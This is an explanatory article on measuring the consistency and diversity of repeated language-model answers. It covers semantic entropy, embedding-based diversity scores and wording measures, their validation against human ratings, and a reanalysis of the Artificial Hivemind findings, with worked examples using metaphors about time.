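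The counts are safer to compare than the pass^20 figures in the paper. Li and colleagues used the biased formula for pass^20, because the unbiased one gives zero to every task with fewer than 20 successes. The biased formula gives Kimi 17.6%, although it passed all 20 attempts on only 13.4% of tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.5%, equals its share of tasks with 20 successes, so it seems to come from the unbiased formula.

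Some of the variation may also come from the simulated customer in each task. Another language model writes the customer's replies, which can differ between attempts.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against reading "never passed" as a zero chance of success. A model with a 10% chance of passing a task would fail 20 attempts in a row 12% of the time. Similarly, a model with a 95% chance would pass 20 in a row 36% of the time.

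### Putting free text into idea groups

Longer answers rarely match word for word, so researchers first have to decide which ones mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) puts two answers in the same idea group if each implies the other, which is called mutual entailment. As answers to a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" imply each other, but "Paris" and "Rome" do not.

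Kuhn and colleagues group the answers by taking them one at a time and comparing each with one member of every existing group. A small language model trained to recognise entailment is given the question with both answers and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction, once in each direction. The answer joins the group if both labels are entailment, and starts a new group if it fits none. They checked the model against 300 hand-labelled answers, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

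A general language model can also label whether one answer entails another. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* because its labels agreed well with people's.

Semantic entropy then measures how evenly the answers spread over the groups. If p_g is the share of group g,

H = −Σ p_g ln p_g

Entropy is zero if all answers fall into one group, and reaches its maximum, ln n, if every answer has its own group. In the original version, p_g comes from the probabilities the model gave to the answers' tokens. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of the three wordings is 0.94, but merging the first two reduces it to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that counts the answers in each group. It did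 about as well, and it also works with models whose token probabilities are hidden.

Grouping the six metaphors about time by central image gives one group of three rivers and three groups of one: a thief, a weaver and the off-topic answer. The modal share is 3/6 = 0.50. Three of the 15 pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.20. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 3 × 1/6 × ln 1/6) = 1.24 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

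Another grouping rule would give different results for the same six answers:

| Two answers match if they have | Group sizes | Modal share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same full meaning | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.79 |
| the same central image | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.24 |
| the same kind of image (thief and weaver are both people) | 3, 2, 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.01 |
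| any metaphor about time, or none | 5, 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Mutual entailment would probably produce the first row. "Time is a river that carries us all away" doesn't imply "Time is a river with no bridges", although most readers would say they share an idea. Entailment was designed for statements that can be true or false, so it is an awkward test for metaphors. A researcher who wants to group answers by image has to tell the labeller to do that.

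The rule can also be too strict for factual answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service was launched. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method split the answers into two groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

### How often the grouping goes wrong

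Later tests found much larger errors than the original check. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested common comparison tools on sets of 1,000 pairs. Entailment classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.29 out of 1 when comparing a short correct answer, such as "It is Paris", with a much longer one with the same meaning.

General-purpose embeddings had the opposite fault of treating different answers as alike. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Correct answers and copies with only the key fact changed still had an average similarity of 0.91, so "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" could end up in one group. These pairs were deliberately difficult, which is one reason the results look so much worse than the 92.7% and 95.5% above.

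Embeddings take less computation because the model processes each answer once, while entailment requires comparing answers in pairs. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) presents a method meant to keep this advantage. It attaches the question to each answer and uses an embedding model trained to separate sentences with different meanings. Hoche and colleagues trained their own embedding model, using pairs of right answers as examples of the same meaning and pairs of one right and one wrong answer as examples of different meanings. Their model improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 comparisons. But the training assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false for "List a capital city in Africa" and for any request for a metaphor.

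Grouping is harder still for open-ended text. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled 55 pairs of steps from solutions to practical puzzles for entailment. Six automated labellers matched the majority verdict on 47.2% to 78.1% of the pairs, with GPT-4o at 72.7%. Three of the six did no better than a labeller that always answered "no", which would have scored 52.7% because people had found no entailment in 29 of the pairs. The people also disagreed fairly often, with kappas between 0.49 and 0.74, so part of the problem is that "the same idea" is not sharply defined.

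### Why the spread of reward scores is a poor substitute

The standard deviation of reward scores can't replace grouping as a measure of consistency, because answers with different content can have similar scores. In the metaphor example, the three river answers score within 0.2 points of one another, and so do the thief and weaver answers, although only the river answers share an image.

One bad answer can also account for most of the spread in scores. The standard deviation of all six scores is 1.36, but it drops to 0.50 without the off-topic answer. The standard deviation mostly reflects differences in estimated quality, which matter for best-of-N but are not the same as differences in content.

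Answers with the same content can also get different scores, because small changes in wording or format can change a reward model's scores, as the tests by Wu and colleagues showed. For example, the scores for ten answers of "Nairobi" could vary widely if some are in bold and some are in a full sentence.

The scores of an AI judge add a further problem, because the judge may not repeat its own score. Ten identical answers would then appear to vary. To separate the two sources of variation, the researcher can have the judge score each answer k times:

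σ²_answers = variance of the answers' average scores − σ²_runs / k

Suppose a judge scores ten answers three times each. Its scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the ten average scores have a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting the variance due to the judge's inconsistency leaves a variance between answers of 25 − 16/3 = 19.7, or a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Reward models don't need this correction because their scores don't vary between runs. In both cases, the result measures variation in the answers' scores rather than in their ideas.

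### What else changes the result

Temperature changes how consistent a model's answers are, even though the model stays the same. In the earlier example, a model continues "Time is a" with "river" (probability 0.5), "thief" (0.3) or "weaver" (0.2) at a temperature of 1. The chance that two answers share an image is 0.50 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.38 at 1 and 0.35 at 2. In the experiments by Tan, Choy and colleagues, semantic entropy rose with temperature. Two models can therefore be compared only at stated settings, and even the same temperature may affect them differently.

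The number of answers matters too. A small pool misses rare ideas, so its entropy is too low on average. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this by comparing small pools with pools of 100 answers. They adapted a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. It starts from the number of groups that contain a single answer, f, and estimates the chance that a new answer would belong to a known group:

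coverage = 1 − f / n

For the six metaphors, f is 3 and coverage is 0.5. Four groups are known, so the estimated total is about 4 / 0.5 = 8. The standard correction from ecology raises the entropy from 1.24 to 1.95 nats, though an estimate from six answers is very rough. McCabe and colleagues used a refined version on pools of ten. For biomedical questions with up to 15 accepted answers, it reduced the average squared error from 1.64–2.04, depending on the model, to 0.69–0.83.

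Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 answers are often enough, but they were trying to predict which answers are wrong. That only requires ranking questions by entropy, so a bias that affects all questions similarly has little effect on the ranking. A researcher who compares a pool of ten answers with a pool of 100 can make a fair comparison by using pairwise agreement, which doesn't have this bias, or by drawing ten answers at random from the larger pool.

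Prompt wording can matter even if the answers to each wording are perfectly consistent. If a model always answered "Nairobi" to one phrasing of the Kenya question and "Mombasa" to another, pairwise agreement would be 1 within each phrasing and 0 between them. Ten draws from one prompt would not reveal this difference. What the prompt includes also matters. Farquhar and colleagues left out the source passages that came with some of their questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

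Finally, answers can vary at temperature zero because of the hardware. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of the result, and a busy server may not always use the same order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The variation is usually small compared with that from random sampling at ordinary temperatures, but a researcher who assumes temperature zero is repeatable may mistake it for an effect of the prompt.

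### When agreement is a good sign

For factual questions, agreement between repeated answers is some evidence that they are right. Farquhar and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where 50% is chance. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the average was 79%, compared with 69% for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The method detects errors that vary between draws, but Farquhar and colleagues state that it doesn't help when a model is wrong in the same way every time.

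Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied those repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5 and one at zero, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. So when a larger model is wrong, its answers may still often agree.

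Semantic entropy picked out self-consistent errors 36% to 54% of the time on the same scale, compared with 82% to 92% for other errors. That result follows almost entirely from the definition, because the researchers selected errors on which all the answers agreed. The frequency of such errors is more informative, but the models date from 2024 and the trend may not hold for newer ones. The count also depends on the temperature, since a higher temperature would make some of the matching answers differ.

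A second model can help reveal consistent errors, which more answers from the first model would only repeat. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

For open-ended prompts, low agreement between answers may be what the user wants. Someone who asks for ten metaphors about time gains little if all ten compare it to a river. Tan, Choy and colleagues therefore treat high semantic entropy as a sign of breadth. They argue that if it were a sign of error, models with higher entropy should complete creative tasks less well, but they found only weak correlations between entropy and task completion.

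However, such a correlation would be hard to detect in their measurements. They drew ten candidates for each step of a solution, so entropy could not exceed ln 10 = 2.30. On the practical puzzles, the averages for 14 models all lay between 1.96 and 2.19. Ten equally weighted candidates have an entropy of 2.16 if two share a group and the other eight each have their own. The models may have produced a new idea almost every time, or the classifier may have split candidates that people would have grouped together. Either way, scores this close to the maximum barely distinguish the models, so they are also weak evidence for the researchers' finding that larger models don't explore more ideas.

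## How is the diversity of a set of answers measured?

Researchers measure diversity by comparing the answers' wording, their embeddings or their ideas. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions, as with these two invented sets of metaphors about time:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Time is a river. Time is a thief. Time is a weaver. | Time is a river. Hours flow past like water. The years run down to the sea. |
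| Distinct-2 (higher means more diverse) | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Self-BLEU-3 (lower means more diverse) | 0.63 | 0 |
| Number of ideas | 3 | 1 |

Distinct-2 and self-BLEU-3 compare wording. By both measures Set 2 is more diverse, although all three of its answers compare time to moving water.

### Wording

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the pool as a share of all its n-grams:

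distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

Set 1 contains nine two-word runs, but "time is" and "is a" each occur three times. Only five of the nine are different, so distinct-2 is 5/9 = 0.56. In Set 2, all 13 are different.

Self-BLEU measures how much of each answer's wording also appears in the other answers. It uses BLEU, a score that researchers developed for checking machine translations against human ones. For two texts of equal length, the version that looks at runs of up to three words is

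BLEU-3 = (p_1 × p_2 × p_3)^(1/3)

where p_n is the share of the first text's n-grams that also occur in the second. "Time is a thief" shares three of its four words with "Time is a river", two of its three two-word runs, and one of its two three-word runs. That gives (0.75 × 0.67 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.63. Self-BLEU averages such scores over the pool.

Both measures take little compute and always give the same result for the same text. They are useful for finding copied phrases, but they don't distinguish a synonym from a new idea.

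### Embeddings

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent two answers, is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The most common embedding measure is the mean pairwise distance:

D = Σ_{i<j} (1 − cos(e_i, e_j)) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Rao's quadratic entropy, which comes from ecology, differs only in that it also pairs each answer with itself, at a distance of zero:

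Q = D × (n − 1) / n

The six metaphors about time are three rivers, a thief, a weaver and an off-topic answer. If the distance between two answers is 0 when they use the same image and 1 otherwise, 12 of the 15 pairs differ, so D is 0.80 and Q is 0.67. With these distances, D equals 1 minus the pairwise agreement.

An average distance doesn't show how the answers are arranged. Suppose one pool has two groups of three identical answers, with a distance of 1 between the groups. In another pool of six, each answer is 0.6 from every other. The average distance D is 0.6 for both pools, but the first has two distinct answers and the second has six.

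The Vendi score, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), can tell these pools apart. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all pairs of answers, with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ of K/n add up to 1, and each shows how much of the pool lies along one independent direction. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

It is 1 if all the answers are identical and n if every pair has a similarity of zero. The pool with two groups scores 2.00 and the evenly spaced pool scores 4.47.

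Effective rank applies the same formula as the Vendi score, but to the singular values of the table of embeddings, divided by their sum. With cosine similarity, the Vendi eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of these singular values, so effective rank gives more weight to rare directions than the Vendi score does. If different images have a similarity of zero, the six metaphors have a Vendi score of 3.46 and an effective rank of 3.87.

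Embeddings of different ideas rarely have a similarity of zero, though. If every pair of different images had a similarity of 0.5, the Vendi score of the same six answers would drop from 3.46 to 2.62. A Vendi score is therefore not a count of ideas, and scores from different embedding models are not directly comparable. Embeddings can also miss small but decisive differences, such as the changed key facts in the tests by Hoche and colleagues.

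In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 embedding measures respond to changes in the number of categories in a dataset, how evenly the items are spread over them, and how different the categories are from one another. Several measures did better than mean pairwise distance on all three. The best overall was graph entropy, which links the embeddings in a network and summarises its structure. Each dataset had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for pools of ten answers.

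### Ideas

Once the answers are sorted into idea groups, the simplest measure is the number of groups. It gives an idea that appears once as much weight as one that dominates the pool. The effective number of ideas takes the shares into account. It is the exponential of the entropy over groups:

effective number = exp(−Σ p_g ln p_g)

The six metaphors have an entropy of 1.24, so their effective number is 3.46, meaning the pool has the same entropy as one with 3.46 equally common ideas. The effective number matches the Vendi score above because the two are equal when any two answers are either identical or completely dissimilar.

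Ecologists use a series of such numbers, called Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare species. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score in the same way. The table gives four Hill numbers for the metaphors, and each row gives rare ideas less weight than the row above.

| Measure | All six answers | Without the off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 4 | 3 |
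| Effective number | 3.46 | 2.59 |
| 1 / Σ p_g² | 3.00 | 2.27 |
| 1 / largest share | 2.00 | 1.67 |

The off-topic answer raises every one of these measures, although it is useless to someone who wants a metaphor. To keep nonsense from increasing measured diversity, researchers can filter it out first or weight diversity by quality, as *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) does.

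Idea measures don't account for how far apart the ideas are, so a thief and a weaver count as no more alike than a thief and a river. The results also depend on the grouping rule. Under the four rules in the previous section, the effective number for these answers ranges from 6.00, when answers are grouped only if they have the same full meaning, to 1.57, when all metaphors about time are grouped together.

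### Answer length and pool size

Distinct-n tends to fall as answers get longer, because longer texts reuse more words. Suppose a model picks words at random from a vocabulary of V equally likely words. The expected number of different words in a text of C words is

V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C)

If words were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, each equally likely, distinct-1 would be about 0.95 for 100 words, 0.63 for 1,000 and 0.20 for 5,000. Expectation-adjusted distinct corrects for length by dividing the number of different words by the number expected from such random draws, instead of by the total number of words. It gives about 1 in all three cases. The adjustment is only approximate for real text, where some words are far more common than others.

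Other wording measures can exaggerate the diversity of short answers. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) calculate the share of an answer's words that are not part of a run of words also found in another answer, and average this share over run lengths of 5 to 12 words. They point out that an answer shorter than the run length counts as entirely unique, even if another answer is identical. Ten copies of "Time is a river" would get the highest possible diversity score. This rarely affected their results, because most of their answers had more than 100 words.

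Length can also affect embeddings, because some embedding models cut off long texts. One of the three models that Chen and colleagues compared uses only the first 384 tokens, so two stories that differ only after that point would get the same embedding.

Pool size also affects measured diversity. Suppose a model always writes "Time is a" followed by "river" (probability 0.5), "thief" (0.3) or "weaver" (0.2). The table shows the average result for pools of different sizes from this model.

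| Measure | 3 answers | 10 answers | Very many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Number of ideas | 2.02 | 2.86 | 3 |
| Effective number | 1.95 | 2.53 | 2.80 |
| Mean pairwise distance (0 or 1 per pair) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

As the pool of answers grows, distinct-1 makes the model look less diverse and the idea counts make it look more diverse. Only the mean pairwise distance stays the same on average. For the other measures, researchers should compare pools of equal size. Filtering out nonsense can make the pools unequal again, so researchers should draw the same number of usable answers from each model and report how many answers they removed.

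### Testing the measures against people

Tests of diversity measures began with Tevet and Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020; published in 2021). They created sets of answers whose diversity they controlled, then checked how well each measure's scores correlated with the intended level. The tasks were to end a short story, reply to an online comment, and continue a three-word prompt.

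In one test, a language model wrote the answers at different temperatures. Word-overlap measures such as distinct-n tracked the temperature well. In a second test, crowd workers wrote sets with either high or low diversity of content, and used varied wording in both. For example, one low-diversity set answered "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" with five ways of saying "not much". Word-overlap measures did poorly on these sets. Measures built on sentence embeddings and similar models did better, but human raters did much better than any automatic measure.

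Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mainly changes the form of answers and has less effect on their content. A rise in distinct-n at a higher temperature is therefore weak evidence that a model has produced more ideas.

In pilot experiments, human raters gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written, so Tevet and Berant had raters judge the quality of one answer first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. They also found that people should rate a whole set rather than the similarity of each pair, and that sets of more than ten answers are hard to rate.

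### Which measures work on poor answers?

Later tests show how much the quality of the answers matters. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared 12 measures on sets of four sentences. Each sentence had to combine given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park", in a sensible way. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse. The table shows the results for four of the measures on sets written by GPT-4-turbo. The low-quality sets contained nonsense or sentences with shuffled words.

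| Measure | All pairs | High-quality sets | Low-quality sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-3 | 48.4% | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 64.0% | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Mean cosine distance | 76.9% | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 79.3% | 77.7% | 80.6% |

Self-BLEU was about as accurate as the mean cosine distance on good sentences but far worse than chance on bad ones, probably because shuffling words breaks up shared phrases without adding ideas. The advantage of embeddings also depended on the task. On a dataset where models explain why a statement makes no sense, self-BLEU-3 matched GPT-4o on 77.3% of pairs and the embedding measures on 76.4% to 77.4%.

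These are rates of agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. Five trained annotators each compared 70 pairs of sets, and on average they agreed with GPT-4o 80.6% of the time. They agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.45). All 70 pairs came from the high-quality sets, so no human checked the results in the low-quality column.

Embedding measures can give nonsense a higher diversity score too. For sets by GPT-4-turbo, the average cosine distance was 0.27 for ordinary sentences and 0.42 for grammatical sentences that made no sense. Shuffling all the words in the ordinary sentences raised the distance only to 0.28.

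Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, try to build a safeguard against nonsense into the measure. They use a base language model (one without chat training) to calculate how surprising each answer is after the model has read the previous ones. If five answers compare time to a river, a sixth river is easy to predict. For the k-th of n answers, this progressive conditional surprise is

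a_k = −log₂ P(answer k | prompt, answers 1 to k − 1) / length of answer k in bytes

The researchers average over many orderings of the answers and take the last value, a_n. Random characters would also be surprising, so they multiply it by a coherence term:

diversity = C × a_n, where C = 2^(−h)

Here h is the average surprise per byte when the model reads each answer on its own. With Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, pure noise scored 0.05, one repeated idea 0.09, and a coherent set with three ideas 0.19. But scrambled text based on several ideas scored 0.29, so the safeguard worked for pure noise but not for partly incoherent text.

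Khoriaty and colleagues also tested the measure on Tevet and Berant's human-written sets, using the single cut-off that best separates high-diversity from low-diversity sets. The measure did best on continuations of three-word prompts, where it classified 84.6% of sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for sentence embeddings. Across all the tasks, its accuracy was between 3.7% and 21.0% lower than that of sentence embeddings.

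They also found a flaw in some of the test data. To make a low-diversity set, a worker chose one of five varied answers and paraphrased it five times. Workers tended to choose dramatic story endings, so the low-diversity sets also differed from the varied ones in how surprising their content was. This is a particular problem for testing a measure based on surprise.

### Repeated answers

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *PLDiv*, propose a measure based on how answers join up as the distance allowed between neighbours grows. In its basic form, the calculation links all n answers in a tree with the smallest possible total length, then adds up the squares of the n − 1 link lengths w:

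PLDiv = ¼ Σ w²

With distances of 0 and 1, the six metaphors have three links of length 1 and two of length 0, so PLDiv is 0.75. Nine more exact copies of a river metaphor add only links of length 0, so PLDiv stays at 0.75, while the effective number would fall from 3.46 to 2.05.

Ba and colleagues compared the diversity measure PLDiv with average human diversity ratings from Tevet and Berant's data, using 200 sets of ten answers for each task. PLDiv matched the ratings well for dialogue replies and three-word prompts but less well for story endings, where 58.1% of the sets contained exact duplicates and people's ratings depended strongly on how many different answers a set had. Its correlation with the ratings improved when they removed the duplicates. A measure that ignores repeats leaves out part of what people mean by diversity, which matters for repeated sampling because a model may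 give the same answer many times.

### Human ratings of story sets

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) compared three ways of training Llama 3.1 8B to write more varied stories. For each of 30 prompts, three people rated a set of five stories from each model on scales of 1 to 5. The researchers calculated the cosine distances separately, from 100 prompts with ten stories each.

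| Training method | Mean cosine distance | Human diversity rating | Human quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.135 | 2.82 | 4.01 |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| DivLM | 0.226 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

DDPO's stories had the highest cosine distance, but people rated them as far less diverse than DivLM's. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest the ratings were lower because DDPO's stories were poor. Only 1.7% of them were complete, according to an automatic check.

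The broken stories may instead have had very different embeddings without containing different plots. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't collect diversity ratings from people told to ignore quality. Either way, DDPO's high cosine distance would mislead anyone looking for a varied set of usable stories.

### Do the measures agree with one another?

Chen and colleagues compared an AI judge, embedding distance and a wording measure on a much larger scale. They used three models, four datasets and five ways of drawing answers, giving 60 combinations, and collected 5,809 sets of ten answers. The AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the diversity of each set and the novelty of each answer. An answer's novelty is how much it differs from ten ordinary answers by the same model to the same prompt.

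The table shows rank correlations between the measures. For single prompts, the researchers compared the novelty of the ten answers in a set, and the diversity of the sets produced by the five methods.

| Measures compared | Novelty, 60 averages | Novelty, answers to one prompt | Diversity, 60 averages | Diversity, sets for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embeddings | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
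| Judge and wording | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Embeddings and wording | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The measures agree fairly well on which methods produce more novel or diverse answers, but much less on which of ten answers to a prompt is the most novel. Quality scores follow the same pattern, since a judge can compare models well and still choose badly among the answers to a single prompt.

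Rankings of methods by diversity depend partly on the measure, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that comparisons between methods hold whichever kind of measure a researcher uses. When they ranked the five methods for each model and dataset, the Kendall correlations between measures were 0.60 to 0.65, which means that two measures disagreed on nearly one in five pairs of methods. The agreement on novelty also results partly from the study's design. One of the five methods was ordinary sampling, and its answers were the reference set, so it came last on novelty by every measure.

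The researchers also argue that random error can't explain the disagreement, because each measure gave almost the same averages when they split the prompts in half. This check rules out noise in the averages but not in the scores of single answers. Some of the low correlations within prompts could come from noise in the judge's scores, or from a narrow range of novelty among the ten answers.

AI judges can't reliably settle such disagreements, because they also disagree with each other. When five judges rated the diversity of the same 95 sets, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.39, compared with 0.65 for novelty. Gemini 3 Flash, the main judge in the study, gave diversity scores 0.6 to 1.2 points higher on average than the other four judges, on a scale of 1 to 5. The choice of embedding model mattered less, as diversity scores from three embedding models correlated at 0.85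 to 0.94 for sets from the same prompt. The comparison has no human ratings, so it can't show which measure is closest to people's views.

### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure should depend on which differences matter to the person using the answers. Distinct-n or self-BLEU is suitable for measuring repeated phrases, as long as the answers are similar in length and the sets being compared are the same size.

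For diversity of ideas, the effective number is the easiest measure to interpret. The researcher should first remove unusable answers, then group the rest by a stated rule and have people check a sample of the groups. If the prompt asks for metaphors, the rule might be to group answers that share the same central image.

When there are too many pools to group, the mean pairwise distance or the Vendi score on embeddings is a reasonable substitute for comparing models or methods. Grouping some of the pools is still worthwhile, to check whether the embedding measure ranks them in the same order. Asking people is safer for finding the most original answer to one prompt, because the automatic measures often give conflicting results for single answers.

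## How alike are repeated answers, and compared with what?

Answers to the same prompt tend to have similar embeddings, partly because they share a subject and a language and are usually about the same length. To call a model repetitive, a researcher needs to know how similar the answers would be if they expressed different ideas, or if different people had written them.

### The Artificial Hivemind results

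For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs among each model's 50 answers to a prompt. In 79% of cases, the average was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

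Prompts that people considered more open-ended produced only slightly more varied answers. Similarity averaged 0.800 on prompts where at least one of three people thought more than 20 reasonable answers were possible, and 0.837 on the others. Paraphrasing the prompt also made little difference. In a test with 30 prompts and 42 models, average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to a paraphrase.

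The study's only baseline was the similarity between answers to different prompts, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. That is very easy to exceed, since a motto and a paragraph about oxygen, for example, have almost nothing in common.

### Do time metaphors fall into two clusters?

The study's best-known example is a plot of the 1,250 answers to the prompt for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the answers' embeddings vary most, then plotted each answer along the top two. The answers form a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

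In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this description on 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models and on 2,150 answers from 43 models, shared by the original researchers. The top two directions captured only about 35% of the variation in the new sample and 18% in the original answers. Answers that are close together on such a plot can therefore be far apart in other directions.

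They also had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. An answer could have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Image | New sample | Original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Both samples have one dominant image and many rarer ones, so the description of two clusters is wrong. The weaver is not the second most common image in either sample.

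But the tail doesn't mean that the models are diverse. In the new sample, 132 answers listed several metaphors instead of giving one, and 26 of the 37 images appeared only in those lists. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of images was 1.86. The relabelling corrects the shape of the distribution but confirms that the models strongly favour one idea for this prompt.

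### How similar are answers with different ideas?

The more important objection is about the baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They separated the ideas by clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts and by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15 prompts.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
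|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. But some repetition remains under this stricter baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compare these shares with the original study's figure of 61.2%, and conclude that the original pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

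That ratio is rough and may understate the repetition within a single model. The 61.2% comes from an extra test with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase diversity, while the ordinary settings gave 79%. Jiang and colleagues call the 61.2% a share of pairs, but like the 79%, it seems to be the share of pools whose average similarity exceeds 0.8. The closest match in the reanalysis is the share of prompts whose typical similarity between different ideas exceeds 0.8, which was 22% with clusters and 7% with labels. Both are much further below 79% than the published ratio suggests. This comparison is also inexact, because the original pools each come from one model and the different-idea pairs come mostly from different models.

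The evidence of repetition is weaker for answers from different models. Average similarity between pairs of models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82. The most similar pairs are clearly above the median for answers with different ideas, but the least similar are at about that median and may be alike only because they answer the same prompt.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' measures of likeness between models has a similar problem. They found that the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight of the 25 models on average. All 50 could come from one model if each model had its own style and ideas, but if the models were indistinguishable, the 50 would be like a random draw, which would include about 22 models. It is hard to say whether eight is high without data from writers known to be diverse.

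### Similar embeddings don't always mean similar ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor prompt for 11 other topics. The table shows six of the 12 topics. The similarities are calculated from the study's figures for Rao's quadratic entropy over all 15 models, and the idea measures come from labels on samples of 100 answers.

| Topic | Average similarity | Answers with the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
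|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.72 | 71.5% | 1.57 |
| Time | 0.70 | 68.0% | 1.63 |
| Ambition | 0.69 | 29.5% | 3.83 |
| Hope | 0.68 | 24.0% | 4.42 |
| Nature | 0.60 | 23.0% | 4.90 |
| Food | 0.57 | 24.0% | 4.33 |

Time is one of the most repetitive topics, so it is a poor example of how models usually behave. Average similarity also reveals little about the ideas in the answers. In the table, time and ambition differ by only 0.01 in average similarity, but the most common idea is more than twice as frequent for time.

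Similarity has the same weakness on single pairs. A pair of answers labelled with the same idea had a higher similarity than a pair labelled with different ideas only 73% of the time, where chance is 50%.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers from Jiang and colleagues' dataset, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with their ratings of similarity in meaning, but only 0.14 with their ratings of similarity in form, such as length and use of lists. One pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 received an overall similarity rating of only 2 out of 5. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61.

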